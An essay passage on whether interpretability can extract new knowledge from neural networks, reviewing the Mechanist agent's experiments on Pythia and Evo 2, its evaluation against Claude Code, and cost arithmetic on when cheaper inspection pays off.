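Wang and colleagues tried Mechanist on language models from the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen families, on an image generator, and on the genome model Evo 2. In a billion-parameter version of Pythia, it identified one attention head (a small component that passes information between words) that is necessary for the model to report what another person believes. When Mechanist switched this head off, accuracy on such questions fell from 86 to 34 per cent, while the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. This is inspection without extraction, because the result helps explain Pythia but doesn't add to what we know about people's beliefs.

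The Evo 2 study is closer to microscope AI. Wang and colleagues asked for DNA that codes for proteins with more helices. Mechanist searched the descriptions of features from an existing sparse autoencoder, chose one linked to helices and strengthened it while Evo 2 wrote new sequences. Across 900 sequences, the average predicted share of helix rose from 43.8 to 56.6 per cent. Strengthening a random feature instead gave 43.2 per cent. When Mechanist strengthened the feature too much, fewer of the sequences could code for a protein.

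By the standard of the seven earlier studies, Mechanist recovered a known concept and showed that editing it changes the output, but confirmed no new claim about nature. Szymczak and colleagues had already edited helix features in RFdiffusion without such a system. Mechanist removed the need for people to choose the feature or design the experiment, although they had already trained the sparse autoencoder. The helix figures are only predictions, since nobody made the proteins.

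Wang and colleagues tested how reliably Mechanist runs experiments by giving it claims from 16 recent interpretability papers without access to the papers. Three human experts scored its work between 83 and 92 per cent on four aspects, such as experimental design and the analysis of results. Claude Code, a general programming agent given the same task, scored roughly 9 to 13 per cent lower. Two language models used as judges also rated Mechanist higher, but by smaller margins.

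This evaluation leaves out most of what matters for extraction. Every claim came from a paper, so the system knew what to look for, and the test can't show how often it would accept a false claim. Wang and colleagues did rate Mechanist's own hypotheses for novelty, but the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored proposals rather than findings. They don't compare Mechanist's cost with that of human researchers, so the paper doesn't show how much cheaper inspection has become. They recommend that people keep setting the goals and judging the results.

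### What cheaper extraction would change

If agents reduced the work involved, that would directly weaken the doubt about extraction. Researchers could then run the full set of checks on unnamed features, which none of the seven studies did. But agents can't find a mechanism that a model never learned, and people still have to test new claims about nature.

The cost of testing limits how much cheaper inspection can help. The laboratory that found extraction too expensive at 600 might spend 450 of that on inspection and 150 on experiments. If agents cut the cost of inspection by nine tenths, the total falls to 195 and the expected gain rises to 305, well above the 99 it would get from using predictions. If inspection costs 150 and experiments cost 450, the same cut lowers the total only to 465. The expected gain is then 35, so the laboratory keeps using the model's predictions. Cheaper inspection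 would therefore help most in fields with cheap tests, such as mathematics and weather forecasting, and least in fields where each test takes months in a laboratory.

The doubt about performance would remain, and might grow, because an agent that can extract knowledge for people can also use it without waiting for them to read it. Those people would know more than before, but they would still be the bottleneck in Gwern's argument. A team that uses agents as inspectors has also given up part of the original proposal, which was meant to make agents unnecessary.

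When there are too many decisions for people to make, making it easier to extract knowledge from networks would help only indirectly. People could use what they learned to build simpler systems, a possibility Hubinger left open. One example is Häfner and colleagues' formula for rogue waves, which a computer can apply to any number of sea conditions without running the network. If agents made such formulas easier to find, more organisations could replace a black box with something they understand, provided they accepted a small loss of accuracy.

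Knowing how a model works would hardly change the doubt about fine motor control, because it doesn't give anyone a skilled robot. For now, the lack of skilled robots limits agents too. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told reporters that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off laboratory tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.
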